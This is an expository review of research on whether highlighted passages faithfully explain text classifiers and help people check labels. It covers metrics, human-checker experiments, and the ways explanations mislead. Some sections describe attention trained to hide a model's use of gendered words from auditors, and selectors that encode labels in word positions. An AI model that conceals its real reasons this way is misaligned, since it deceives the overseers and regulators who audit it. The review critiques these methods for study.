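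Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, tested something similar. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to name the features of a text that a previous judgment had probably missed. In their experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, with the majority vote of a large and varied group as the standard. Everyone saw the conversation and the judgment of one demographic group. The other help varied:

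| Additional help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Features chosen without regard to the earlier judgment | 48.0% |
| A strong model's direct prediction | 48.2% |
| Features chosen to add to the earlier judgment | 60.9% |

The text and the task were the same in all four versions, so the 11-point gain came from telling people what to consider. This suggests that part of the problem is the help people get rather than the task. It is surprising that the direct prediction failed, because a label alone raised accuracy by 11 points in the hotel experiment. Perhaps people who had already been shown one judgment didn't know what to do with a second that contradicted it. Even 60.9% is too low for anyone to rely on such a check.

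Organisations can also write down what the label means. The Snapchat moderators, for example, worked from a written policy. Checking whether a post "breaks rule 4" is easier than checking whether "most people would find this toxic", though somebody still has to interpret the rule.

### Does the person improve on the model?

In the hotel results, people with the best help reached 74.6% accuracy, while the classifier alone reached 87%, so the company would have got more labels right without the checkers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same pattern in eight earlier results, where explanations raised people's accuracy but the model alone would have done better than the person and model together.

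They therefore tested whether explanations help when people and the model are about equally accurate. Crowd workers judged beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school admission test with a model's help. On the beer reviews, unaided people scored 82% and the model 84%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.18 × 0.16, or about 3% of reviews, so at least one of them is right on 97%. They disagree on 28%. Settling those disagreements by coin toss gives 83% accuracy, slightly below the model alone, so any gain depends on the person's ability to tell when the model is wrong.

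On the beer reviews, people who saw the model's label and confidence reached 89% accuracy, and people who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. On all three tasks, people working with the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone, but adding explanations to the confidence figure did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both labels, highlighting both only when the model was unsure, and using highlights chosen by a person. None of these was significantly better.

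Highlights for the predicted label tended to raise people's accuracy when the model was right, but when it was wrong they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews, and written explanations did the same on the law school questions. On the book reviews, highlights instead raised accuracy on the model's errors by 5%, possibly because most people found those errors obvious. Participants saw the right answer after every item, so they could work out when to distrust the model. People who check labels for a living seldom get feedback that quickly.

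One reply is that speed should be measured as well as accuracy. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) studies a task whose stakes ruled out full automation, so the relevant comparison was with people working alone. People with AI help had an F1 score of about 97, compared with 94.5 for people without it, and finished significantly sooner. By that standard, highlights that save time without raising accuracy could still be worthwhile. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study speed, although some of their participants said the highlights helped them read faster.

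A second reply is that an average over all participants hides whether the help improved the weak ones, the strong ones or both. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) makes this point. In that study, people working with a model that was 58% accurate outperformed it with every style of explanation and without any. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defends complementarity as a measure because it is easier to define than trust, whose meaning researchers dispute.

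Larger collections of experiments mostly support Bansal's caution. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports a similar review of 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

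Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave an explanation. This is compatible with Bansal's finding, despite the apparent conflict. People gained most when the AI was stronger than they were, and an explanation can then help by making them agree with the AI more often, as the heat maps did with the hotel reviews. The analysis also can't show that the explanations caused the gains, because the experiments that used them differed from the others in other ways.

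If a classifier improves from 87% to 97% on fake reviews while readers stay at 51%, the readers have even less to contribute. They are most likely to help where their mistakes differ from the model's, which is why *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes the correlation between human and model errors in its theory. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models deciding easy cases quickly and giving human moderators reasons on the hard ones. Moderators would then see mostly ambiguous posts, where correct reasons have helped people but wrong ones have misled them.

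## How is it tested whether the passage is what the model used?

To test whether the classifier used a passage, researchers delete the passage and measure how much the classifier's confidence changes, as in the removal scores described earlier. The results are easy to misread. For example, confidence may fall because of the cutting itself rather than the missing words.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

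DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed the two scores that later studies commonly use. ERASER is a benchmark made up of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. Let *m*(*x*) be the classifier's confidence in its label when it reads the full text *x*, *m*(*r*) its confidence when it reads only the rationale *r*, and *m*(*x*∖*r*) its confidence when it reads everything except the rationale. Then

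sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*∖*r*).

A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, meaning the classifier loses little confidence when given only the rationale, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning the classifier loses a lot of confidence when the rationale is removed from the text.

Suppose a classifier labels a trial report "low risk" with a confidence of 0.92. Its confidence in that label is 0.88 when it is given only the highlighted sentence about double blinding, and 0.35 when it is given the report without that sentence. The sufficiency score is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57. The classifier is almost as confident with the sentence alone as with the whole report, and without the sentence it would assign the other label.

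Some methods score every word instead of marking a passage. For these, DeYoung and colleagues treat the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn as the passage and average the results. On film reviews, the words that LIME ranked highest had a comprehensiveness of 0.19 and a sufficiency of 0.09, compared with 0.06 and 0.33 for randomly ranked words. LIME found words that mattered to the classifier, although removing them lowered its confidence only a little on average.

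DeYoung and colleagues don't apply these scores to systems whose predictor reads only the extract, because they consider such systems faithful by construction. For all other systems, they say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

### When the evidence appears twice

Now suppose that the classifier's confidence without the highlighted sentence is 0.90 instead of 0.35. The sufficiency score is still 0.04, but comprehensiveness falls to 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02. Comprehensiveness can be this low even if the classifier used the sentence, because the methods section may also state that neither the patients nor the assessors knew the treatment. As with removal scores, each statement can make up for the loss of the other. Deleting both might lower the confidence to 0.35, which would give the pair a comprehensiveness of 0.57.

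Deleting statements in groups could solve this, but nobody knows in advance which ones to group. Trying every possible pair in a 300-sentence report would take 44,850 tests, and pairs would not be enough for some reports, which mention blinding more than twice.

In their 2020 comparison of human highlights, Carton and colleagues found a Wikipedia comment that contained two insults, only one of which the annotator had marked. The classifier was fully confident when given the marked insult alone, but deleting that insult from the comment lowered its confidence by only 0.001.

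A classifier may often stay confident about a film review without the highlighted words, since reviewers repeat their opinions. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) separated the highlighted tenth of the words in film reviews from the rest and measured a BERT model's confidence on each part. It averaged 85.8% on the highlighted words and 77.7% on the rest. The second figure could be high because reviewers repeated themselves or because the highlights missed the important words.

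### Text with holes in it

A classifier trained on whole articles has probably never been given one reduced to a few scattered words, so critics object that its confidence may fall because the text is unlike its training data rather than because the evidence is gone. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that this version of the objection is too weak, because for a particular classifier there is no doubt that removing the words caused the drop.

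Their own objection is that the classifier never learned how to respond to such text, so its response depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers it started training with. They give the example of a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a blank marker, so every test compares the model's response to the word with its response to the marker. The training data never included the marker, so the response to it reflects nothing the model learned about sentiment.

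The way of removing words matters too. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from the same texts in five ways:

- deleting them outright
- replacing them with a blank marker
- setting their internal representation to zero
- hiding them from the model's attention
- averaging the model's predictions over likely replacement words

On short film reviews, BERT was up to 10 percentage points less accurate with zeroed words than with blank markers, so accuracy depended on more than the missing information. Using blank markers or hiding the words generally reduced accuracy the least.

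Their remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete text as well. For each training text, they add a copy that keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random, under the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the models much less sensitive to missing words. It also lowered many of the scores. On one set of yes/no questions, the best comprehensiveness found by random trial fell from 0.56 to 0.32, so much of the original score had apparently come from the model's reaction to incomplete text. But the new scores describe the retrained classifier, so they can't establish what an existing one used.

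Words with a good sufficiency score are also easy to find by trial and error. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the best one, which scored better than LIME's choice in 9 of 10 comparisons. Several quite different sets of words may therefore be enough for the same label. Hsia and colleagues show that a developer can greatly raise both scores without changing the classifier's predictions or highlights on ordinary text.

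### Correcting for the default answer

Scores also depend on the classifier. Carton and colleagues tested the same human highlights on four kinds of model. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, was generally the most accurate, but in five of six datasets the highlights scored lower on sufficiency with it than with much simpler models. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had settled. If two systems use different models, a difference in their scores may have little to do with the quality of their highlights.

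Some classifiers favour one label regardless of the text. In one example, a harmless Wikipedia comment had no highlighted words. The classifier was almost as confident of "no attack" when given no text as with the whole comment, so the empty highlight had a nearly perfect sufficiency score.

Carton and colleagues correct for this by also running the classifier on an empty text, written ∅. The difference *N* = *m*(*x*) − *m*(∅) is the confidence that the whole text adds. They then express both scores as shares of *N*:

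normalised sufficiency = 1 − [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)] / *N*

normalised comprehensiveness = [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*∖*r*)] / *N*.

They limit both scores to the range from 0 to 1, and a high value is now good for both. The table shows the correction applied to the trial report, with invented figures for the empty text.

| | Evidence in one place | Evidence repeated | Classifier favours "low risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
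| Confidence, full text | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Confidence, passage alone | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Confidence, rest of text | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Confidence, empty text | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The last two columns have the same uncorrected scores, 0.04 and 0.02. Normalised sufficiency differs between them, because the passage restores nearly all the confidence that the text adds in one case and less than half in the other. The correction doesn't solve the problem of repeated evidence, where normalised comprehensiveness is still close to zero.

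Fidelity curves, also from Carton and colleagues, give more detail about the highlighted words. The researchers take a growing share of words out of the highlight at random, return them to the rest of the text, and recalculate both normalised scores each time. How fast the scores fall depends on the kind of highlight:

| Highlight | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with every word informative | Falls fast | Falls fast |
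| Repeats its evidence | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
| Contains many irrelevant words | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Contains words that only work together | Falls fast | Falls slowly |

A highlight with three insults is still sufficient if one of them is left out. But that insult is now in the rest of the text, where it is enough for the classifier to detect an attack, so comprehensiveness falls at once. Carton and colleagues saw this pattern in film reviews and personal attacks, while the highlighted words in MultiRC behaved as if the classifier needed them together.

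### Is the passage better than random words?

Removing almost any large part of a text can lower a classifier's confidence, so a score is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compare each highlight with 50 random sets of the same number of words. They keep only the highlighted fifth of a text and calculate a score that is essentially Carton and colleagues' normalised sufficiency. The win rate is the share of random sets that the highlight beats, so 50% means the highlight is no better than chance.

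They either delete the words outside the highlight or replace them with words from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away a label. In their example, a model is 0.78 confident that "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" is positive, and 0.50 confident when given an empty text. The highlight is "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the other words deleted, the confidence is 0.72, so the highlight keeps (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the confidence the text adds. With the other words replaced, the confidence is 0.61 and the share is 39%. The win rate falls from 92% to 68%.

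Basu and Chakraborty tested seven open language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. The table shows some of the win rates for highlights based on attention weights.

| Model and task | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
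| GPT-2, short film reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |

The sentence-pair task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For Llama 3.2, the same highlights look very faithful by one method and worse than random by the other. Such large gaps were unusual. Basu and Chakraborty set a win rate of 55% as the threshold for positive evidence, and switching methods moved the win rate across that threshold in five of the 28 comparisons.

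With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and highlighting method had win rates below 50%. Most of these combinations used gradients to choose the highlights. In one short review that praised a film as gorgeous, witty and seductive, the gradient method highlighted the word "a", and all 50 random sets beat it.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both methods and treating a disagreement between them as real uncertainty. They acknowledge that the replacement words may still hint at the label. Their test shows only how the output responds to changes in the text, not what happens inside the model.

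### What a good sufficiency score reflects

A passage's sufficiency score depends on the rest of the text as well as on how strong the passage is as evidence. Suppose a classifier is 0.88 confident when it reads only the "double blind" sentence, whichever report the sentence comes from. In one report, its confidence on the full text is 0.92, so the score is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. Another report also mentions that the nurse who scored the pain knew who got the drug, which lowers the confidence on the full text to 0.60 and the score to 0.60 − 0.88 = −0.28. Lower scores are usually treated as better, so the sentence gets a better score in the second report even though it is no stronger as evidence. A negative score could be a useful warning that something in the unmarked text counts against the label.

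Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (*Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, 2025) tested what the score captures in four small models, using human highlights from six datasets. They expected highlights with low scores to be the most informative, and therefore the most useful for training. For BERT, the correlation between a dataset's average score and the benefit from training with its highlights was −0.49, the direction they expected, but with so few datasets it could easily be chance. For the other models, the relationship was weak or absent. The score was also unrelated to how well a model could learn to find the highlighted words.

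For individual texts, the relationship tended to be reversed. Kamp and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on the tenth of texts with the highest scores, where the unmarked words added most to the model's confidence, and the tenth with the lowest scores. For each model, they used the task in which training on highlights had helped it most. Accuracy was higher on the high-scoring texts by 62 percentage points for BERT and 75 for GPT-Neo, but by only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

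This result probably follows in part from how the score is calculated. Kamp and colleagues measured confidence in the correct label, which is high on the full text when the model is right and low when it is wrong. This raises the score for right answers, whatever the highlight contains. Their broader conclusion doesn't depend on this pattern. They propose calling the score "contextual impact" because it reflects how the surrounding text affects the prediction more than how strong the passage is.

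### Does a convincing passage tend to be a faithful one?

Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing a highlight with the words people marked. Suppose a person marked six words, the system marked eight, and four are the same. Precision is 4/8 and recall is 4/6, which gives an F1 score of 0.57. Intersection over union divides the number of shared words by the number that either marked, here 4/10. ERASER counts a passage as a match only if this figure is above 0.5, so the example would be a miss. For methods that score every word, ERASER measures whether the words people marked tend to score higher than the others.

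Researchers can also ask people to rate passages or choose between them. DeYoung and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Strout and colleagues of a network that Zhang and colleagues had built for trial reports and film reviews. People preferred the network's rationales when it had been trained on human-marked passages. Ratings can credit a good passage that the annotators didn't mark, which overlap measures count as an error. But researchers need new ratings for every new system, while they can reuse the annotators' marks.

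Overlap also depends on whose marks the researchers use. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied hate speech datasets in which several people had marked each post. The average intersection over union between annotators was 0.35 for English posts and 0.67 for Portuguese ones. In one English example, three people marked nine different words between them, but at least two of them agreed on only six. One model highlighted exactly those six words and another highlighted all nine. The first model scores 1.0 and the second 0.67 if the majority's marks are the standard, but the scores are reversed if every marked word counts.

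Even if highlights closely match the words people marked, that doesn't show the model used those words. On film reviews in ERASER, highlights from attention weights matched the human marks better than LIME's did, but LIME's scored higher on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the highlighted words are removed. On the sentence-pair task, LIME did better on both measures.

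For three models on the sentence-pair task, Basu and Chakraborty tested whether highlights that overlapped more with human marks also had higher win rates against random words. Across about 400 texts per model, all the correlations were smaller than 0.04 in size, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

A sample of this size would reliably detect only correlations of 0.14 or more, so a weaker relationship could exist. The test covered only one task, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Noise in the win rates could also have pulled the correlations towards zero. Even so, a correlation of 0.14 would account for only about 2% of the variation, so someone who finds a highlight convincing has learned very little about its faithfulness.

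### Language models' own reasons

Researchers can apply the same tests when a language model quotes a passage as its reason. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, had four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters classify texts and then extract the words that supported their answers. They compared these words with the words people had marked, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

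| Task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film review sentences | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Signs of forced labour in news articles | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| Evidence for or against climate claims | 0.12 to 0.24 |

In the news articles, agreement was 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability and 0.21 to 0.48 for excessive overtime, a sign with clearer keywords. For the climate claims, agreement among the human annotators was only 0.36, so even a very good model could not have scored much higher. The comparison covers only texts that the models had classified correctly.

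Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness on the first two tasks by hiding words step by step and measuring how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. Hiding the words the model had extracted generally caused the steepest early drop, at least as steep as the drop from hiding the words people had marked. Two attribution methods, which trace an output back through the network to each input word, did less well. They often picked out the name of a news agency or formatting, such as the marker for the beginning of a text.

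This comparison probably favours the models' own reasons. Brandl and Eberle searched for the most damaging order in which to hide the extracted and human-marked words, but for the attribution methods they used the order given by the methods' own scores. Hiding the models' extracted words in random order had a weaker effect. Kamp and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Fayyaz and colleagues that instead found attribution methods more faithful than the reasons models gave when prompted. It is therefore still unclear which kind of highlight better shows what a language model used.

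### What the tests can tell someone checking one document

A developer with access to the classifier can run the basic test on a single document, since it takes only a few extra runs. Comparing the passage with 50 random ones under two removal methods takes about 100 more. If the document is long enough for the cuts not to confuse the classifier, the results suggest where to look:

| Passage alone | Rest of the text | Likely explanation |
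|---|---|---|
| Confidence stays high | Confidence falls | The label depends on the passage |
| Confidence stays high | Confidence stays high | The evidence is repeated, or the classifier favours this label |
| Confidence falls | Confidence falls | The classifier needs the passage and its context together |
| Confidence falls | Confidence stays high | The label depends mainly on other text |

If the label depends mainly on text outside the highlighted passage, the checker has a reason to read further, although the passage may still be good evidence. If the classifier's confidence stays high both when the passage is removed and when only the passage is kept, running the classifier on an empty text can show whether it favours that label regardless of the text.

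Published scores are less useful for this purpose because they are averages. A reviewer can't tell from a win rate of 77% across 500 texts whether the highlight in the next trial report is faithful. None of these studies showed the scores to people who were checking labels, so we don't know whether seeing the scores would save time or help people catch errors.

The tests also can't show that a label is right, since they measure only what the classifier responds to.

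## How can a convincing passage mislead the person who checks it?

Some passages are enough to prove a label on their own. For example, "The trial enrolled adults aged 65 to 80" proves the label "mentions older adults". Someone checking only that label may not need to know what the classifier responded to, because the label is right whether the classifier used that sentence, reacted to the word "geriatric" in the title, or guessed.

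*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defends this view, arguing that for a single isolated decision, the faithfulness of an explanation matters less than whether people can use it to verify the answer. Some faithful explanations take too much effort to verify. For example, a heat map that colours words in all 300 sentences of a trial report may be completely faithful, but a reviewer would have to read the whole report to interpret it.

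The argument works if the passage proves the label and the checker has nothing else to judge. But most passages only make a label more likely, the system chose the passage from many others, and the checker often also has to decide how much to trust the classifier on the next text.

### Support without proof

The sentence "The study was performed double blind" supports the label "low risk of bias" without proving it. How much support it gives depends on how often the system would display such a sentence when the label is wrong:

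odds after seeing the passage = odds before × (share of texts with this label that yield such a passage) / (share of texts with the other label that yield one).

A passage proves the label if no text with the other label could yield it. How the system chose the passage then doesn't matter, because even the most thorough search could not have found it in a wrongly labelled text. Otherwise, the probability that a wrongly labelled text would yield the passage depends on how the system chose it.

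### A passage picked from many

The figures in this table are invented. They describe film reviews and a system that shows one sentence of praise as evidence for the label "positive".

| What the system does | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a sentence at random, and it is praise | 70% | 20% | 3.5 to 1 for "positive" |
| Searches for praise and finds some | 99% | 60% | 1.65 to 1 for "positive" |
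| Searches for praise and finds none | 1% | 40% | 40 to 1 for "negative" |

If half of all reviews are positive, a randomly drawn sentence of praise raises the chance that the review is positive from 50% to 78%. If the system searched the review for praise, the same sentence raises the chance to only 62%, because most negative reviews also contain some praise. A failed search is much more informative than a successful one, but a system that always displays its best candidate, however weak, doesn't show the checker when the search has failed.

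Longer texts make the problem worse. The invented figures roughly fit four-sentence reviews in which each sentence independently has a 70% or 20% chance of being praise. The chance of at least one sentence of praise is then 1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 99% or 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%. The next table extends the calculation to other lengths.

| Sentences in the review | Negative reviews with some praise | Odds from a successful search |
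|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 59% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 8 | 83% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 16 | 97% | 1.03 to 1 |
| 32 | 99.9% | 1.00 to 1 |

The film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues annotated average 32 sentences. If the sentences in a review that long were independent, one sentence of praise would be almost no evidence that the review is positive. The problem is smaller in real reviews, because a critic who hates a film tends to hate most of it. But a single passage still tends to be weaker evidence in a longer text, and highlighting can save the most reading on long texts.

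A selected passage can still be strong evidence if it is unusual enough. Suppose that half of positive reviews, but only 2% of negative ones, contain a sentence as enthusiastic as "the best film of the year". Finding one favors the positive label by 25 to 1, even after a thorough search. Checkers should therefore ask how often a text with the opposite label would contain anything this strong, rather than whether the passage fits the label.

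A real passage from a text can easily suggest the wrong label. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, built a system that searches a review for evidence of whichever label a user names, right or wrong. Crowd workers were warned that some passages might be tricks, then guessed the sentiment from the selected words alone. When the system searched hotel reviews about cleanliness for evidence of the wrong label, workers guessed the wrong sentiment 69% of the time.

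Many of those passages were about something other than cleanliness. In another example, the true evidence for a positive label on a beer's appearance is "two inches of frothy light brown head". For the opposite label, the system picked "really light body like water", which describes how the beer feels in the mouth. A reader would need the full review to notice the change of subject.

### From one label to the next thousand

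To predict how a classifier will behave on other texts, a person needs to know its real reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* gives an invented example of a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The classifier wrongly labels the review negative because the word "Iran" often appears in negative reviews. If the film were about Hawaii, the label would be positive. But the system highlights "disappointed" because it has learned to highlight what people would, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason.

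This highlight does no harm to someone checking only this label, who sees a mild complaint in a friendly review and overturns the label. But a developer who wants to know what went wrong will conclude that the classifier overreacts to "disappointed" and try to fix that, while the classifier continues to mark down reviews of films about Iran.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. To test an explanation, researchers ask the observer to predict the model's output on a slightly altered text, once with the explanation and once without it. The word "disappointed" would fail this test on the Hawaii version of the review.

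Few professional reviewers judge each label in isolation. After fifty trial reports, a reviewer has an idea of when the classifier is reliable, and will probably spend less time on labels that seem safe. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn what a system can do over time. But unfaithful explanations can lead the reviewer to check less carefully where the classifier is unreliable, even if each highlight was good evidence for its own label.

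### How a selector can smuggle the label

Even when the predictor receives only the extract, the selector has access to the whole text and can pass on the label through its choice of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case in which the selector keeps only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then label every review correctly by learning only which position the word came from, though the word may be one like "the", which gives the person checking no evidence for the label.

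The researchers caused a milder version of this by giving the selector a label predicted from the full text. They trained the selector on reviews of beers' appearance and let it keep 10% of the words. Precision here is the share of selected words that people had marked as about appearance.

| Version | Accuracy of the label | Precision of the extract |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Lei and colleagues | 82.1% | 86.1% |
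| Selector also receives a predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| The same, with a second predictor on the leftover words | 86.2% | 85.7% |

The labels became more accurate while the extracts became less relevant. In a review that compared a beer to swamp water, the selector with the predicted label kept ". looks", "no" and "no". The second predictor fixed most of this. It works like the one Carton and colleagues used for personal attacks, so a selector that keeps only a code word is penalized for all the evidence it left out. With the second predictor, the extract for the same review included "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

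Jacovi and Goldberg tested how common such codes might be by training a separate network to predict a system's labels from the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without the words. The table shows the network's performance in per cent.

| Task | Chance | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| Topic of news items | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
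| Sentiment of film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Reviews of electronics | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| Treatment effects in trial abstracts | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

In most cases, the positions of the selected words alone reveal something about the label, and they usually reveal more with the method that trains the selector and predictor together. Restricting the predictor to the extract therefore doesn't guarantee that the label came from the meaning of the words. This doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions, which may be related to the label for an innocent reason, such as happy reviewers putting their verdict first.

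A checker would be suspicious of a lone comma, so a code is more dangerous when it looks like a reason. In another invented example from the same paper, a customer writes that a plastic book holder is sturdy and nice but too expensive, and that its clamps fall off. The selector keeps only the word "nice", and the predictor outputs "positive". In effect, the selector has classified the review using its whole text, and nobody can see how.

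The predictor and the checker also interpret the word "nice" differently. During training, the predictor learned how often a review is positive when this selector picks "nice", which may be nearly always. The checker knows only how often people write "nice" in negative reviews.

### Attention that hides the reason

Developers can also train a classifier to conceal its reasons. Many highlighting systems colour the words with the largest attention weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, added a penalty to training of

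−λ · log(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the share of attention on a list of forbidden words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as they approach all of it.

In one task, a classifier read short biographies and decided whether each person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, so words such as "she" and "Mr" were useful clues. One network read each text in both directions and carried information from word to word. It gave the gendered words 50% of its attention and reached 96.4% accuracy. With the penalty, their share fell below 0.1% and accuracy didn't change. The same kind of network reached only 93.3% when the biographies contained no gendered words, so the penalised network must still have been using them.

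The network could still use the forbidden words because each word's internal representation also contains information about its neighbours. It can attend to "medicine" and still pick up the "Ms." a few words earlier. A simpler network with no such connections made the internal values for the forbidden words larger, so that even a tiny attention weight was enough. The method also worked on BERT. The smaller networks lost much accuracy on only one task, which mixed film reviews with irrelevant sentences.

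Three graduate students then read 50 highlighted biographies from each version and judged whether gender had influenced the prediction. They thought it had in 66% of cases with the ordinary highlights and in none with the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as highly as the ordinary ones for capturing what drove the predictions (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00). The sample was very small, but the answers were nearly unanimous.

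The highlighted phrase "practices medicine" is good evidence for someone checking whether Ms. X is a physician, but it would lead an auditor checking for discrimination to the wrong conclusion. Pruthi and colleagues warn that a dishonest company could mislead regulators this way.

### Training for passages that people like

Even an honest developer has a reason to make highlights more plausible, because people prefer plausible highlights. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) took the network that Zhang and colleagues had built for trial reports and trained two versions of it on film reviews, one with sentences that people had marked and one without. Crowd workers compared two copies of a review, each with three highlighted sentences, and judged which highlights better supported the label. They preferred the highlights from the version trained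 on human marks for 43% of reviews and those from the other version for 20%, and rated the two equal for 36%.

The workers saw only the 166 reviews, out of 200, that both versions had labelled correctly. Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both had got wrong, where the version trained on human marks tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other highlighted more sentences that supported the right one. They call this inconclusive, and judging by the published accuracies, it rests on only about nine reviews. If this holds more generally, the highlights that people like best are the worst for catching errors, because training for plausibility removes the mismatch between label and passage that would help a checker notice a mistake.

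Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility at all. A system designed to persuade serves a different goal from the user's, which is to understand, and they compare its convincing explanation of a wrong answer to a lie rather than an honest mistake. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, reply that the objection depends on what the training changes. They leave the highlighting method alone and train the classifier to rely on the words that people marked. The training pushes it to respond more strongly to those words than to random words from the same text. If this works, the highlights look better because the classifier bases its answers on better evidence.

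The researchers tested this with three kinds of small model on three datasets. In eight of the nine combinations, accuracy rose or fell by less than one percentage point. In the ninth, a simple word-count model for hate speech, it fell by 9.35 points. That model also had the largest gain in plausibility, 7 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 0.4 to 2.5 points for the others. The researchers chose each model by hand after seeing the test results, so the figures are probably slightly too favorable.

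The effect on faithfulness was mixed. Sufficiency improved in most cases, by up to 0.40, though part of that gain was to be expected because the classifiers had been trained on marked words alone. Comprehensiveness mostly got slightly worse. The highlights still reflect what the classifier does, so the reply answers the charge of dishonesty fairly well. It doesn't resolve the worry about errors, because Resck and colleagues didn't ask people to check any labels, and a classifier that relies on human-looking reasons will also produce human-looking highlights when it is wrong.

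### Do explanations of wrong labels look different?

People could spot wrong labels more easily if the explanations for them differed recognisably from the explanations for correct ones. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, found such a difference in free-text explanations. The language model DeepSeek-R1 labelled about 100,000 texts and explained each label. A separate linear classifier then identified up to five words in each text that most favoured a label and up to five that counted most against it. The table shows the share of these words that the explanations mentioned.

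| Texts | Favourable words, label right | Favourable words, label wrong | Contrary words, label right | Contrary words, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| News items | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

On all three sets of texts, explanations of wrong labels mentioned fewer favourable words and more contrary ones than explanations of right labels. But the difference is too small to help much with a single text. On film reviews, explanations mentioned an average of about 1.4 of five favourable words when the label was right and 1.1 when it was wrong. The language model was right on 96.5% of the reviews, so most warnings based on such a small difference would be false alarms.

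The result may partly depend on how Patil defined the words. The paper describes them in one place as favouring the predicted label and in another as favouring the linear classifier's label. Under the second definition, whenever the language model is wrong and the linear classifier is right, an explanation that consistently supports the wrong label will mention "contrary" words. It would then be measured as self-contradictory even though a reader would find it coherent. The words also come from an outside classifier, so the figures don't show what the language model relied on.

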